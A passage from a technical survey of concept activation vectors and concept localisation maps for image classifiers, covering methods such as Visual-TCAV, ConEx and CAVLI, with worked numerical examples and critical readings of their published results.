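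Two features of the test favour occlusion. SCDB images have a black background, so placing a black square on an empty area changes nothing, whereas it would change a photo. Every picture also contained the concept, so the test didn't measure what the maps highlight when the concept is absent. Net2Vec's segmentation test didn't measure this either.

Localisation improved from VGG16 to ResNet50 to SE-ResNeXt-50, and Lucieri and colleagues conclude that more complex networks represent concepts better. They say that the accuracy of the concept classifiers supports this. In the preprint, however, the table of these accuracies shows the opposite:

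| Network | Accuracy for the two classes | Average accuracy for the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97.5% | 85.7% |
| ResNet50 | 93.5% | 81.1% |
| SE-ResNeXt-50 | 95.6% | 72.8% |

The table's columns may have been mixed up. If the table is right, the network with the best maps had the worst concept detectors. That is possible, because the maps were scored only on pictures that contained the concept, while accuracy also depends on pictures without it. A vector that responds to hexagons and some other shapes would produce false positives but still locate most hexagons. Either way, three networks are too few to establish a rule about complexity, and good localisation does not guarantee good detection.

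### Sideburns that turned out to be beards

Lucieri and colleagues also trained SE-ResNeXt-50 to classify CelebA faces as male or female, and it reached 98.6% accuracy. CelebA has no masks for its attributes, so here they judged the maps by eye.

Occlusion maps for "lipstick" reliably highlighted the lips, while the gradient maps often included the cheeks. For "bald", the occlusion maps were almost perfect on the forehead and scalp, and the gradient maps consistently failed.

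The errors were more informative because they showed what the vectors had captured, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The concept classifiers for facial hair were all more than 80% accurate, but the maps for "sideburns" never located sideburns and highlighted beards instead. The maps for "goatee" and "moustache" rarely distinguished between the two. For "bald", the classifier often classified hats as baldness, and the map then highlighted the hat.

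Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learnt a general representation of facial hair, because telling a goatee from a moustache doesn't help to tell men from women. That is plausible, but the fault could also lie in the vector, if most of the training examples with sideburns had beards too. An engineer could check by retraining the vector, using faces with beards but no sideburns as negative examples. If the new vector can detect sideburns in new photos, the network did encode the difference between sideburns and beards.

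ExAID, a tool that explains skin lesion classifications to doctors, used the occlusion version of the method, according to *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022). *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) adds that ExAID can display a concept's locations for all the images in a dataset at once, which helps people spot systematic errors.

### What a black square adds

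Covering part of a photo removes what was there, but it also adds a black square. The network may never have seen such squares in training, so a change in the score can come from the square itself. Lucieri and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion always shifts the input away from the data the network was trained on.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much this matters for class predictions. They blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in photos and ran a ResNet50 on the altered photos. As they covered more patches, its predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares more than the photo. The predicted class changed quickly even when they covered the least relevant patches first. With a quarter of the photo covered, most predictions had nothing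 to do with its content.

A concept score is computed from the same altered activations, so it is almost certainly affected too. But the effect should be much smaller in a Concept Localization Map, where a single 30-pixel square covers only 1.8% of a 224-pixel photo. The risk is greatest for concepts that resemble the square. For example, a black square on a pale sky has sharp, dark edges, which could raise the score for stripes and partly offset the drop from covering real stripes.

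Choosing another fill colour does not easily solve the problem. Jain and colleagues tested eight fill colours with LIME, a method that scores the regions of a photo by switching them off in various combinations. For the ResNet50, explanations made with different colours agreed hardly better than random ones did. Training the network on photos with missing patches reduced the problem, but it produces a different network from the one the engineer wanted to examine. Vision transformers process a photo as a set of patches and can leave some out, which largely avoided the bias. For convolutional networks, Lucieri and colleagues propose filling the gap with plausible image content.

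An easier precaution is to cover something irrelevant as well and compare the effects. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using bird classifiers with named concepts, such as "red wing", built in as outputs. They blurred the body part that a concept refers to, then a random region, then an unrelated part of the bird. These built-in concepts are not CAVs, but the test would be the same.

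In one model, blurring the right part lowered the concept score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring the random region lowered it by about 0.017, and blurring the unrelated part by about 0.031. Blurring almost any part of the bird has the same effect, so the fall of 0.034 is little evidence that the model uses the wing to score a wing concept.

Later methods do not use altered photos. *CE-FAM* (2025) uses the gradient of a concept score only to weight a layer's feature maps, and *ConEx* (2026) computes its concept maps from the feature maps without gradients or occlusion.

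### Other scores and other attribution methods

The score need not be a dot product. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that photos of striped animals may form several clusters, with tigers in one place and zebras in another, and that no flat boundary may separate them from the rest. They replaced the concept score with a density:

$$\rho(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(z, z_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(z, z_n^-)$$

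The function κ is large when two points are close together, so ρ is positive where examples with the concept are more densely packed than examples without it. Any attribution method that works for a class score also works for ρ, although some need ρ to be differentiable.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used Integrated Gradients, which gradually changes a baseline input, often a black image, into the photo. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The resulting values add up to the difference between the photo's score and the baseline's, unlike those in a plain gradient map. A known drawback is that with a black baseline, the multiplication gives every black pixel a value of zero.

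They then checked that concept maps differed from class maps. For handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, the two kinds of map were only weakly correlated, with coefficients below 0.25 in absolute value. Maps for most pairs of concepts were also weakly correlated, and the exceptions made sense. For example, the maps for "loop" and "curvature" in digits had a correlation of 0.71, since most loops are curved. The low correlations show that the maps depend on the concept, but not that they highlight the right place.

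The researchers also tested the method on a medical dataset where the correct answer was known. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict which of them would die of it. Doctors grade these cancers from 1 to 5 using two Gleason scores. The network received the scores but not the grade. Classifiers trained on its activations recognised the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, and the attributions correctly ranked the Gleason scores as the most important inputs overall. This task is far easier than finding stripes among 50,000 pixels, because the network had only a handful of inputs.

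### Changing the input to strengthen the concept

Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, leave the question "Where is the concept in this input?" and ask what would have to change for the network to represent more of it. They start with a trained probe P, which gives a number between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no concept, and look for the smallest change δ to the input x that brings this number to a chosen value o:

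$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda_1\,\big|P(z(x \odot \delta)) - o\big| + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\, x \odot \delta)$$

The symbol ⊙ stands for an operation that applies the change in a way that suits the data, such as addition for a table of numbers. The first term pulls the probe's output towards o, and the second keeps the new input close to the old one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms.

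The result differs from a concept map. If the probe already gives nearly 1 for a zebra photo and the target o is 1, the method changes almost nothing, even though the photo is full of stripes. For a photo of a horse, it would alter the picture until the probe detects stripes, and the alterations would show what the probe counts as stripes. The method is therefore a way to inspect the vector, and it locates the concept only indirectly. Setting o = 0 for the zebra would show what must be removed, which is closer to localisation, but Hammersborg and Strümke tested only strengthening concepts.

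Their clearest result comes from a small network trained on Californian housing data. The concept was the number of bedrooms per household member, so the correct change was more bedrooms, fewer people, or both. In all five examples shown, the method lowered the number of people. In three, it also raised the number of bedrooms, but it raised the total number of rooms, which is not part of the concept, by about as much or more. In one, it raised the median income. The probe's direction thus combined the concept with features correlated with it, which the probe's accuracy may not reveal.

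For images, the direct approach failed. With so many pixels to adjust, the search could satisfy the probe by adding faint noise all over the picture, which says nothing about how the network represents the concept in normal images. Hammersborg and Strümke therefore changed the compressed representation of an autoencoder and let it rebuild the picture:

$$x \odot \delta = D(E(x) + \delta)$$

The encoder E compresses the picture and the decoder D rebuilds it. The result looks more natural, but it depends on what the autoencoder can produce. Strengthening the concept "has a loop" in handwritten digits changed many of them so much that it was hard to tell which changes the concept required.

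In a simplified chess game on a 6 × 6 board, Hammersborg and Strümke strengthened the concept "threat to the queen" by adding and removing pieces. Most attempts succeeded, but many also changed pieces unrelated to the threat. They suspect this happened because searching among legal positions is difficult, not because of how the network represents a threat. The result also depends on the balance between the two terms. For the concept "lightness" in one picture of clothing, they kept λ₁ at 1, set λ₂ to 0.1, 0.75 and 5, and got three very different pictures. An engineer should therefore try several settings and trust only the changes that recur.

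## 2023–2026: concept maps read from feature maps, and the concept's share in a prediction

A concept map shows where in a photo there is evidence for stripes, and a saliency map shows which parts influenced the label "zebra". If both highlight the flank, the stripes are a likely reason for the label. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) turned this comparison into a score for a single photo.

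CAVLI divides the photo into small patches of similar colour, called superpixels, and makes many copies of the photo with random patches covered. For each copy, it records the network's output for "zebra" and TCAV's directional derivative S for stripes. Two linear models then estimate how much each patch raises these two values. Every patch thus gets a decision weight, as in LIME, and a concept weight, and a heatmap of the concept weights serves as the concept map. The Concept Dependency Score (CDS) is

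$$\text{CDS}(x) = r \cdot S(x)$$

where r is the correlation between the two sets of weights and S(x) is the derivative for the uncovered photo. If r = 0.6 and S = 0.5, the score is 0.3. But it is also 0.3 if both values are negative, which would mean that a step towards stripes lowers the zebra score and that the two maps highlight different patches.

The concept weights are harder to interpret than they look. S measures sensitivity, so a patch gets a high weight if uncovering it makes the network more sensitive to stripes, whether or not the patch is striped. The choice of layer adds another problem. In their main experiments, Shukla and colleagues used the penultimate layer, after which a classifier only applies one linear layer and converts the results to probabilities. If S is the derivative of the raw class score, it is the same for every copy, and no patch can affect it. If S is the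 derivative of the probability q, it varies, but mostly because q does. With two classes, it is

$$S = q(1-q)\,(u_1 - u_2)\cdot v$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The concept enters only through the last factor, which is the same for every copy, so the maps for stripes, grass and fur would be identical apart from their sign and strength. With a thousand classes the link is looser, but the concept weights still partly repeat the decision weights, which distorts the correlation between them.

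The published results don't settle whether the score works. Shukla and colleagues averaged it over 100 photos per class and compared it with TCAV. According to their text, stripes had the highest score for zebras in GoogLeNet and ResNet50, and grassland had the highest in InceptionNet. Their table shows the reverse, with 0.26 for grassland and 0.17 for stripes in GoogLeNet. TCAV ranked stripes first in all three networks. Even agreement with TCAV would be weak evidence, because TCAV counts the signs of the same derivative S that CAVLI multiplies by.

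They also trained a smile classifier on faces in which smiling was correlated with being female. The average score was highest for smiling women (0.013) and lowest for smiling men (0.004). This fits the bias in the data, but the gap is tiny and they give no error margin.

Even a perfect overlap between the concept map and the saliency map would not answer the original question, because the concept maps for stripes, fur and outline could all match the saliency map. To tell these concepts apart, a method has to use the channels as well as the locations.

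### One weight per channel

A convolutional layer already holds a grid of values for every channel, so a concept map needs neither altered photos nor gradients. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, compute a CAV as a difference of means, which they chose for its stability, and average its weights over all positions. The result is a pooled CAV, with one weight per channel. Their concept map is the weighted sum of the channels at each position, with negative values set to zero:

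$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} v_{k,i,j}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and $v_{k,i,j}$ is the CAV's weight for that value. The map has the same form as Net2Vec's weighted sum without the thresholds, but the engineer needs only photos with and without stripes, not masks. Computing it takes one forward pass, whereas the occlusion maps of 2020 took about 400.

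Averaging over positions might seem crude, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give a reason for it. A flattened CAV needs examples with stripes in every part of the photo, and its many weights leave more room for accidental patterns. If each channel has only one weight, the dot product becomes

$$v \cdot z = \sum_k w_k \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)$$

and depends only on each channel's total. The engineer can therefore add up each channel first and learn the weights from the totals. For a difference of means, this gives the same direction as pooling the finished CAV, because both steps only take averages. For an SVM or logistic regression, the order matters, because a classifier trained on totals generally finds different weights.

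Pooling can also lose information about position. If a CAV gives a channel the weight 3 in the top half of the grid and −3 in the bottom half, pooling averages these weights to 0, which removes the channel's contribution. This matters little for stripes, which can appear anywhere, but more for "sky", where position is part of the evidence.

The map can be no finer than the layer's grid. De Santis and colleagues found that earlier layers gave finer maps for the pews in a church but did not recognise cars well. They also use the map to check the CAV. If the map for "stripes" highlights the grass, the engineer knows something is wrong with the CAV before using it for anything else.

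### Scaling the map

A raw map has no natural scale. One could stretch each map so that its highest value is 1, but then an empty beach would get a bright spot too. De Santis and colleagues instead use the engineer's own examples to decide what counts as bright. They compute a raw map for each example and summarise it by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values:

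$$\text{chmean}(M) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}$$

For a map with the values 4, 1, 1 and 0, this gives 18/6 = 3. The ordinary mean is 1.5 and the maximum is 4, so the contraharmonic mean emphasises the active area without relying on a single position. The upper bound u is the median of these summaries over the photos with the concept, and the lower bound ℓ is the median over the negatives. The scaled map is

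$$\hat M_{ij} = \frac{\min(\max(M_{ij}, \ell), u) - \ell}{u - \ell}$$

With ℓ = 1 and u = 5, a raw value of 3 becomes 0.5, anything below 1 becomes 0, and anything above 5 becomes 1. A photo without stripes should therefore give an almost blank map. The scale depends on the examples, so if the engineer collected only close-ups of bold stripes, the faint stripes of a distant zebra would look dim on the map.

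*ConEx* also uses a pooled difference of means but builds it from parts of photos. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, then looks for them in the photos. ConEx keeps a concept if it appears in at least 15% of the class's photos and if the outlined regions overlap enough with the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. The engineer doesn't have to collect examples, but the method can find only attributes that GPT-4o proposes and GroundedSAM can outline.

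For each concept, ConEx takes 100 regions that show it and 100 regions that show other concepts. It sends a mask through the network along with the photo and, at each layer, keeps only activations from inside the region. This avoids the artificial edges that would come from cutting out the region and filling the rest with black. It also makes grass around a heron's legs unlikely to become part of the vector for "yellow legs".

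To scale its maps, ConEx averages the activations of the positive regions, computes the raw map of this average, and takes its highest value as 1:

$$\hat M_{ij} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{M_{ij}}{\max_{i,j} M^{+}_{ij}}\right)$$

Here $M^+$ is the map of the positive centroid (the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). ConEx's scale differs from Visual-TCAV's in two ways. It has no lower bound, so weak responses in a photo without the concept stay visible, and its upper bound can be too low because averaging flattens peaks. For example, if two regions each give a raw map with one peak of 4, at different positions, and zeros elsewhere, their average has two peaks of 2. Any value above 2 in a new photo then appears at full strength.

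### A map that sums to the concept score

Setting negative values to zero makes a map easier to look at, but it removes evidence against the concept. The map then no longer matches the concept score, v·z + b, that the engineer uses for detection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues connect the two by keeping the negative values and dividing the bias equally among the positions:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_k v_{k,i,j}\,A_k(i,j)$$

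The values of this map add up exactly to the concept score. The shift also helps when the bias is large. Without it, the map could have positive values everywhere, indicating stripes, even in a photo with a negative score, which the CAV classifies as not striped. An alternative is to subtract each channel's average activation before weighting it, but this requires a set of background photos.

A layer with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid is enough to work this through. The pooled CAV is (2, −1), the bias is −1, and the channels are

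$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In the top-left position, the weighted sum is 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5. Over the whole grid, the weighted sum and the shifted map are

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}4.75&-2.25\\-0.25&-0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The weighted sum adds up to 3, so the concept score is 3 − 1 = 2. Subtracting a quarter from each position gives the shifted map, which also adds up to 2. For display, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge and smooth the map and then hide its negative values, so it no longer sums to the score. In this example, only the 4.75 would remain visible. An engineer who wants to know why a photo scored low should look at the map before these changes.

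Suppose a second input has a weighted sum of 2 at all four positions. Its concept score is 8 − 1 = 7, compared with 2 for the first input, but its highest value is only 2, compared with 5. The second input therefore ranks higher by concept score but lower by highest value. The first input is like a photo with a small, clearly striped object, and the second is like a photo with a faint texture all over.

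Which ranking is better depends on the concept. For "dog", a strong response in one place is probably better evidence than a weak one everywhere. The total can also miss a small object. If the top-right value in the first input were −6 instead of −2, the score would fall to −2 and the photo would count as not striped, although the evidence in the top-left corner is unchanged. Using the peak avoids this, but a single accidental response can cause a false detection, and the peak needs its own threshold. The same choice arises in transformers, with tokens in place of grid positions.

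### From presence to contribution

None of these maps uses anything the network does after the chosen layer. To estimate how much the stripes contributed to the label, De Santis and colleagues first ask how much each activation contributed. They apply Integrated Gradients to the feature maps instead of the pixels, with a layer of zeros as the baseline:

$$G_k(i,j) = A_k(i,j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h(tA)}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\,dt$$

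Here h is again the raw score for the class, A is all the channels together, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations. The values of G add up to h(A) − h(0), which is how much the activations raise the class score. Because the formula multiplies by the activation, a channel that has zero activation on a beach gets 0 there, however sensitive the network is to it.

Next, they discard the negative values of G and rescale the others so that they add up to a number between 0 and 1. This number is 1 for the class whose score rose most, and proportionally less for other classes. Call the rescaled values $\hat G$. The concept's attribution a combines them with the pooled CAV and the scaled map:

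$$a = \sum_{i,j} \hat M_{ij} \sum_k \hat w_k\,\hat G_k(i,j), \qquad \hat w_k = \frac{\max(0, w_k)}{\max_m w_m}$$

A value of $\hat G$ therefore counts only to the extent that its channel is associated with the concept and its position is bright in the map.

For the first input above, suppose the map's bounds are ℓ = 1 and u = 5, so the scaled map is 1 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere. The pooled CAV (2, −1) becomes $\hat w$ = (1, 0). Suppose the rest of the network is linear and adds 0.5 to the zebra score for each unit of activation in channel 1 and 0.25 for each unit in channel 2. The two channels' totals are 4 and 5, so together they raise the score by 2 + 1.25 = 3.25. If zebra has the largest rise of any class, dividing by 3.25 makes the contributions sum to 1. Only the 3 units of channel 1 in the top-left corner count towards stripes. They contribute 1.5, so a = 1.5/3.25 ≈ 0.46.

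Attributions for different concepts can overlap, so a value of 0.46 for stripes doesn't mean that other things account for the remaining 54%. Suppose the engineer also tests "bars" and "zebra pattern", and both have nearly the same pooled CAV as stripes. Each concept gets about 0.46 for the same activations, and the three add up to about 1.38, more than the whole prediction. De Santis and colleagues give the milder example of cars and wheels, and warn against adding attributions. Because of this overlap, the engineer also can't tell from the values whether they have tested all the concepts that matter.

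Bianchi, Campi and colleagues reduce this double counting in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*. Their method finds concepts automatically by cutting out the patches of a photo that groups of feature maps respond to, and explains the concepts with Visual-TCAV. It can optionally merge concepts whose CAVs have a cosine similarity above 0.85. This removes near-duplicates, but cars and wheels could still share credit.

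The attribution also can't detect when a network uses the absence of something. If a class score rises because a channel's activation is 0, that channel's G is also 0. A network trained by De Santis and colleagues did this.

### A test with coloured tags

De Santis and colleagues adapted the caption experiment that Kim and colleagues had used to test TCAV. They pasted tags into some photos of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Each tag was a letter in a coloured square of random size, placed at random. Cucumbers had a cyan "C", taxis a magenta "T" and zebras a purple "Z". They then trained five small convolutional networks on versions of the dataset with tags in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the photos.

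To find out what each network relied on, they tested it on 200 photos per class with the wrong tag: taxis with a Z, cucumbers with a T, and zebras with a C. As with the captions, a drop in accuracy meant the tag mattered more. They computed the attributions for the objects and tags on the same photos, in the last convolutional layer.

Networks trained on more tagged photos were less accurate. Accuracy fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks labelled as taxis because of the "T" tag. The attributions for "cucumber" and "T" changed accordingly. For zebras, the attribution for the animal fell with accuracy, while the attribution for the "C" tag rose. De Santis and colleagues show these trends in a graph but give no coefficient for how closely the attributions follow accuracy.

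The network trained only on tagged photos labelled a photo as a zebra if it had neither a C nor a T tag, whether or not it had a Z. The attribution for the Z tag was correctly near zero, but no attribution for a concept in the photo could have shown that the label depended on the absence of the other two tags. De Santis and colleagues found this dependence by looking at how the network labelled photos without those tags.

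TCAV did worse on the same networks. It matched the expected result for the network trained without tags, but gave high scores to both objects and tags in the other four, even as those networks' accuracy changed. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV using only the signs of the directional derivatives. The comparison may put TCAV at a disadvantage. If only averaging and a linear layer follow the layer they tested, the TCAV score for a given CAV can only be 0 or 1, so it can't reflect a gradual change.

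The tags can also be used to test the maps, because the tags' positions are known. De Santis and colleagues compared four ways of scaling a map, using the network trained only on tagged photos. They used 200 photos with each tag and 200 without it, and averaged the results over three layers. Overlap is a version of IoU that uses the map's values directly instead of applying a cut-off.

| How the map is scaled | Overlap with the tag (C / T) | Average map value without the tag (C / T) |
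|---|---|---|
| By examples, contraharmonic mean | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.003 / 0.001 |
| By examples, maximum | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.0001 / 0.0003 |
| By examples, ordinary mean | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Each map by its own lowest and highest value | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.44 / 0.27 |

When the tag was present, stretching each map by its own values worked almost as well as the method's usual scale. When the tag was absent, the stretched maps were bright over much of the photo, while maps on the usual scale were nearly blank. Lucieri and colleagues had tested their maps only on pictures that contained the concept, so they would have missed this difference. A bright cyan square is a much easier concept than stripes, so maps for natural concepts are probably less clean.

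### Removing the concept from larger networks

For large networks trained on natural photos, nobody knows the correct attributions. De Santis and colleagues therefore removed the concept from the activations and measured how far the class score fell. Write A(i,j) for the list of activations at one position and w for the pooled CAV. They compute how far the activations extend along w and subtract whatever exceeds the average for random photos, $\bar c$:

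$$c_{ij} = \frac{A(i,j)\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad A'(i,j) = A(i,j) - t\,\max(0,\ c_{ij} - \bar c)\,w$$

The removal is complete at t = 1. In the example, the top-left activations are (3, 1) and w is (2, −1), so c = 5/5 = 1. If $\bar c$ is 0, the activations become (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2), and their weighted sum falls from 5 to 0.

Removing the stripes lowers the top-left corner's contribution to the zebra score from 0.5 · 3 + 0.25 · 1 = 1.75 to 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 = 1. The loss of 0.75 is 23% of the total of 3.25, half the attribution of 46%. The drop is smaller because removing the stripes also raises channel 2, which has a negative weight for stripes but a positive one for zebras, and the attribution ignores channels with negative concept weights. The attribution therefore does not predict how much the score would fall if the concept were removed.

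The order of the concepts is more reliable than the size of their attributions. De Santis and colleagues removed concepts in 49 combinations of concept and class, with 200 photos for each, and ranked the concepts for each class by attribution. They then averaged how far the class score stood above its value after complete removal, as they moved from complete removal back to the original activations in ten steps:

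| Network | Highest attribution | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 4.23 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| InceptionV3 | 2.16 | 1.12 | 0.27 |
| VGG16 | 1.50 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

In all three networks, removing the concept with the highest attribution had the largest average effect. But each class had only three concepts to rank, and the removal used the same pooled CAVs as the attributions. If the vector for stripes also captures grass, both the attribution and the removal effect for stripes will include the effect of grass.

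De Santis and colleagues also tested whether the explanations are easy to interpret. They showed GPT-5, a language model that accepts images, explanations for 60 photos and asked whether the object or the tag mattered more. The explanations came from the networks trained without tags and with tags only. GPT-5 was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM (a popular kind of saliency map), and 66% with Integrated Gradients on the pixels.

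The design of this test favours Visual-TCAV. Its explanations included a separate map, example pictures and a number for each concept, so GPT-5 could compare two numbers. With a saliency map, GPT-5 had to infer which concept the bright pixels belonged to. The result is good evidence that naming the concepts prevents misreadings, but it adds little evidence that the numbers are correct. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would do as well as GPT-5.

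### Presence times relevance in ConEx

ConEx combines a concept map with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). This method passes the class score backwards through the network and, at each layer, divides it among the units that produced it. Write $R_k(i,j)$ for the relevance that reaches channel k at position (i, j). The concept's importance at that position is

$$I_{ij} = \hat M_{ij} \sum_k \max(0, w_k)\,R_k(i,j)$$

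ConEx has almost the same structure as Visual-TCAV but uses LRP in place of Integrated Gradients. A position scores 0 if it lacks either stripes or relevance. ConEx keeps the result as a map, so the engineer can see which stripes mattered.

To weight the concepts against each other, ConEx also runs a masking test. It covers the parts of the photo where the concept map exceeds its own average and measures the relative drop in the probability p of the class:

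$$\text{weight} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\text{masked}})}{p(x)}$$

The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. ConEx then multiplies each concept's importance map by its weight and adds up the weighted maps for all the concepts of the class.

The weight measures the effect of a region rather than a concept. Covering a heron's beak removes its colour, shape and outline together, so "yellow beak" and "long beak" would get nearly the same weight. ConEx also uses the map's average as its cut-off. Some positions exceed that average unless the map is completely flat, so ConEx covers part of the photo even when the concept is hardly present. The importance map is then faint, which limits the error, but the weight alone is not evidence that the photo contains the concept.

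Jain and colleagues showed that masking can also change the prediction for reasons unrelated to the photo's content. *ConEx* reports tests that filled the masked areas with noise, blurring and patches from other photos as well as black. The differences between methods varied by less than 2% across these fills, so the choice of fill doesn't explain ConEx's lead, though it could still affect the weights for an individual photo.

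### How well ConEx's maps performed

One test compared the combined maps with human-drawn outlines of the objects in ImageNet photos. ConEx reached an average IoU of 0.76 on ResNet50, 0.72 on DenseNet121 and 0.74 on ConvNeXt, three convolutional classifiers. The best saliency method in the comparison, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), reached 0.75, 0.69 and 0.72, and Grad-CAM reached about 0.6.

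These figures don't measure how well each concept is localised, because the outlines cover whole objects and the maps combine all the concepts of a class. A map for "yellow legs" that highlighted the heron's wings would hardly lower the result. ConEx also selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object, which helps it in this test. Measuring localisation would require comparing each concept's map with a mask of that concept, as De Santis and colleagues did for the tags.

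Insertion and deletion are the standard tests of faithfulness. Insertion reveals a photo's pixels in order of importance and measures how quickly the probability of the class rises, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes the pixels in the same order, and lower scores are better. On ImageNet with ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion and 8.5 for deletion, compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for IIA and 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. ConEx came first in all nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, though by small margins over the best competitor (0.5 to 1.3 points for insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 for deletion).

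*ConEx* reports how its own procedure performs when the concept vectors are made from whole photos, as in Visual-TCAV, instead of from segmented regions. On one network, insertion fell from 59.2 to 57.0 and deletion worsened from 8.3 to 10.6, so vectors from segmented regions worked better within this procedure. *ConEx* does not compare the two complete methods directly, because Visual-TCAV maps one concept at a time and one concept seldom explains an entire prediction. The results therefore don't show which method gives better answers about a single concept.

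Most of the gain doesn't depend on LRP. Replacing LRP with other attribution methods and combining those with the concept maps also raised their insertion scores, from 54.9 to 58.7 for Grad-CAM and from 47.5 to 57.0 for SHAP.

FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), comes closest to testing the contribution of individual concepts. ConEx used these parts as its concepts instead of looking for its own. The program that draws the birds can leave out a part without putting a black square in its place. The test, which used 500 images from 50 classes, compares the importance a method gives each part with the drop in the class score when that part is missing.

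ConEx scored highest, at 0.64, followed by AblationCAM, a saliency method that switches off channels one by one, at 0.61. The score is ½ + ½ρ, where ρ is the average rank correlation between importance and effect, so it runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no correlation. ConEx's 0.64 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.28. Even with five clearly separate parts, the best method ordered them only slightly better than chance.

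## 2024–2025: tests of whether the vector represents the chosen concept

A CAV trained to represent horses may represent grass instead, because most photos of horses also show grass. If 90% of an engineer's horse photos contain grass and only 10% of the other photos do, a perfect grass detector would label 90% of the photos correctly as "horse" or "no horse". Testing the CAV on new photos doesn't reveal the problem, because new horse photos usually show grass too. The correlation between grass and horses is spurious, since grass predicts the concept without being part of it. Concept alignment is the degree to which a CAV represents the chosen concept rather than things that occur with it.

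Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues distinguish poor alignment from low accuracy, which is less dangerous because engineers notice it. If a layer doesn't encode horses along any direction, a horse CAV has low accuracy. A horse CAV that relies on grass has high accuracy, and people tend to believe its label. Researchers who let software discover directions must inspect each one before naming it, but few people question a vector they trained as "horse" themselves.

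### A horse detector trained without horses

How accurate can a CAV be if it has learnt only the things that occur with a concept? To find out, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took 148 object concepts from Broden, such as horse, car and building, and a late layer of ResNet50. For each concept, they went through four steps:

1. Train an ordinary CAV on 50 photos with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photos without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as horse photos.
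3. Train a second CAV to separate these 50 false positives from ordinary photos without horses.
4. Test both CAVs on the same 100 photos with horses and 100 without.

The second vector, a false-positive CAV, reached 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary CAV and 50% for guessing. It therefore achieved about three quarters of the ordinary CAV's gain over guessing (24 of 31 percentage points) without being trained on any examples of the concept.

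The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44, and those for "countertop" and "toilet", the most similar pair of different concepts, had a similarity of 0.54.

The accuracy is better evidence than the similarity, which partly results from the procedure. The ordinary CAV selected the false positives, so they all lie on its positive side, and a vector that separates them from other photos is likely to point in a similar direction to the ordinary CAV.

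The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, but those for "dog" seemed to share the features of living animals. Fur and legs are real features of dogs, even though cats have them too. The 74% figure would also be too high if Broden's labels missed some horses. Still, the result shows that high accuracy is possible without learning what distinguishes a horse from its surroundings or from similar things.

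Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to repair the ordinary CAV by subtracting the part it shares with the false-positive CAV. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the result is

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\,v_{\text{fp}}$$

If v = (0.8, 0.6) and $v_{\text{fp}}$ = (0, 1), their dot product is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 $v_{\text{fp}}$ from v gives the cured vector (0.8, 0). For "car", the picture generated to strongly activate the ordinary CAV contained vegetation and pieces of road. These were much fainter in the picture generated for the cured vector.

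They judged this by eye and did not measure whether the vectors were better detectors after the subtraction. For "dog", the subtraction might remove fur as well as grass. An alternative is to add the false positives to the negative examples and retrain, but the experiment doesn't show which method works better.

### New backgrounds and true outlines

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then compared CAVs made from classifiers, differences of means and segmentation masks. They trained the mask-based vectors much as Net2Vec did, and included photos without the concept, whose masks are empty, so the vectors also had to learn when to leave a photo unmarked. They also averaged the classifier's vector and the mask-trained one to make a mixed CAV.

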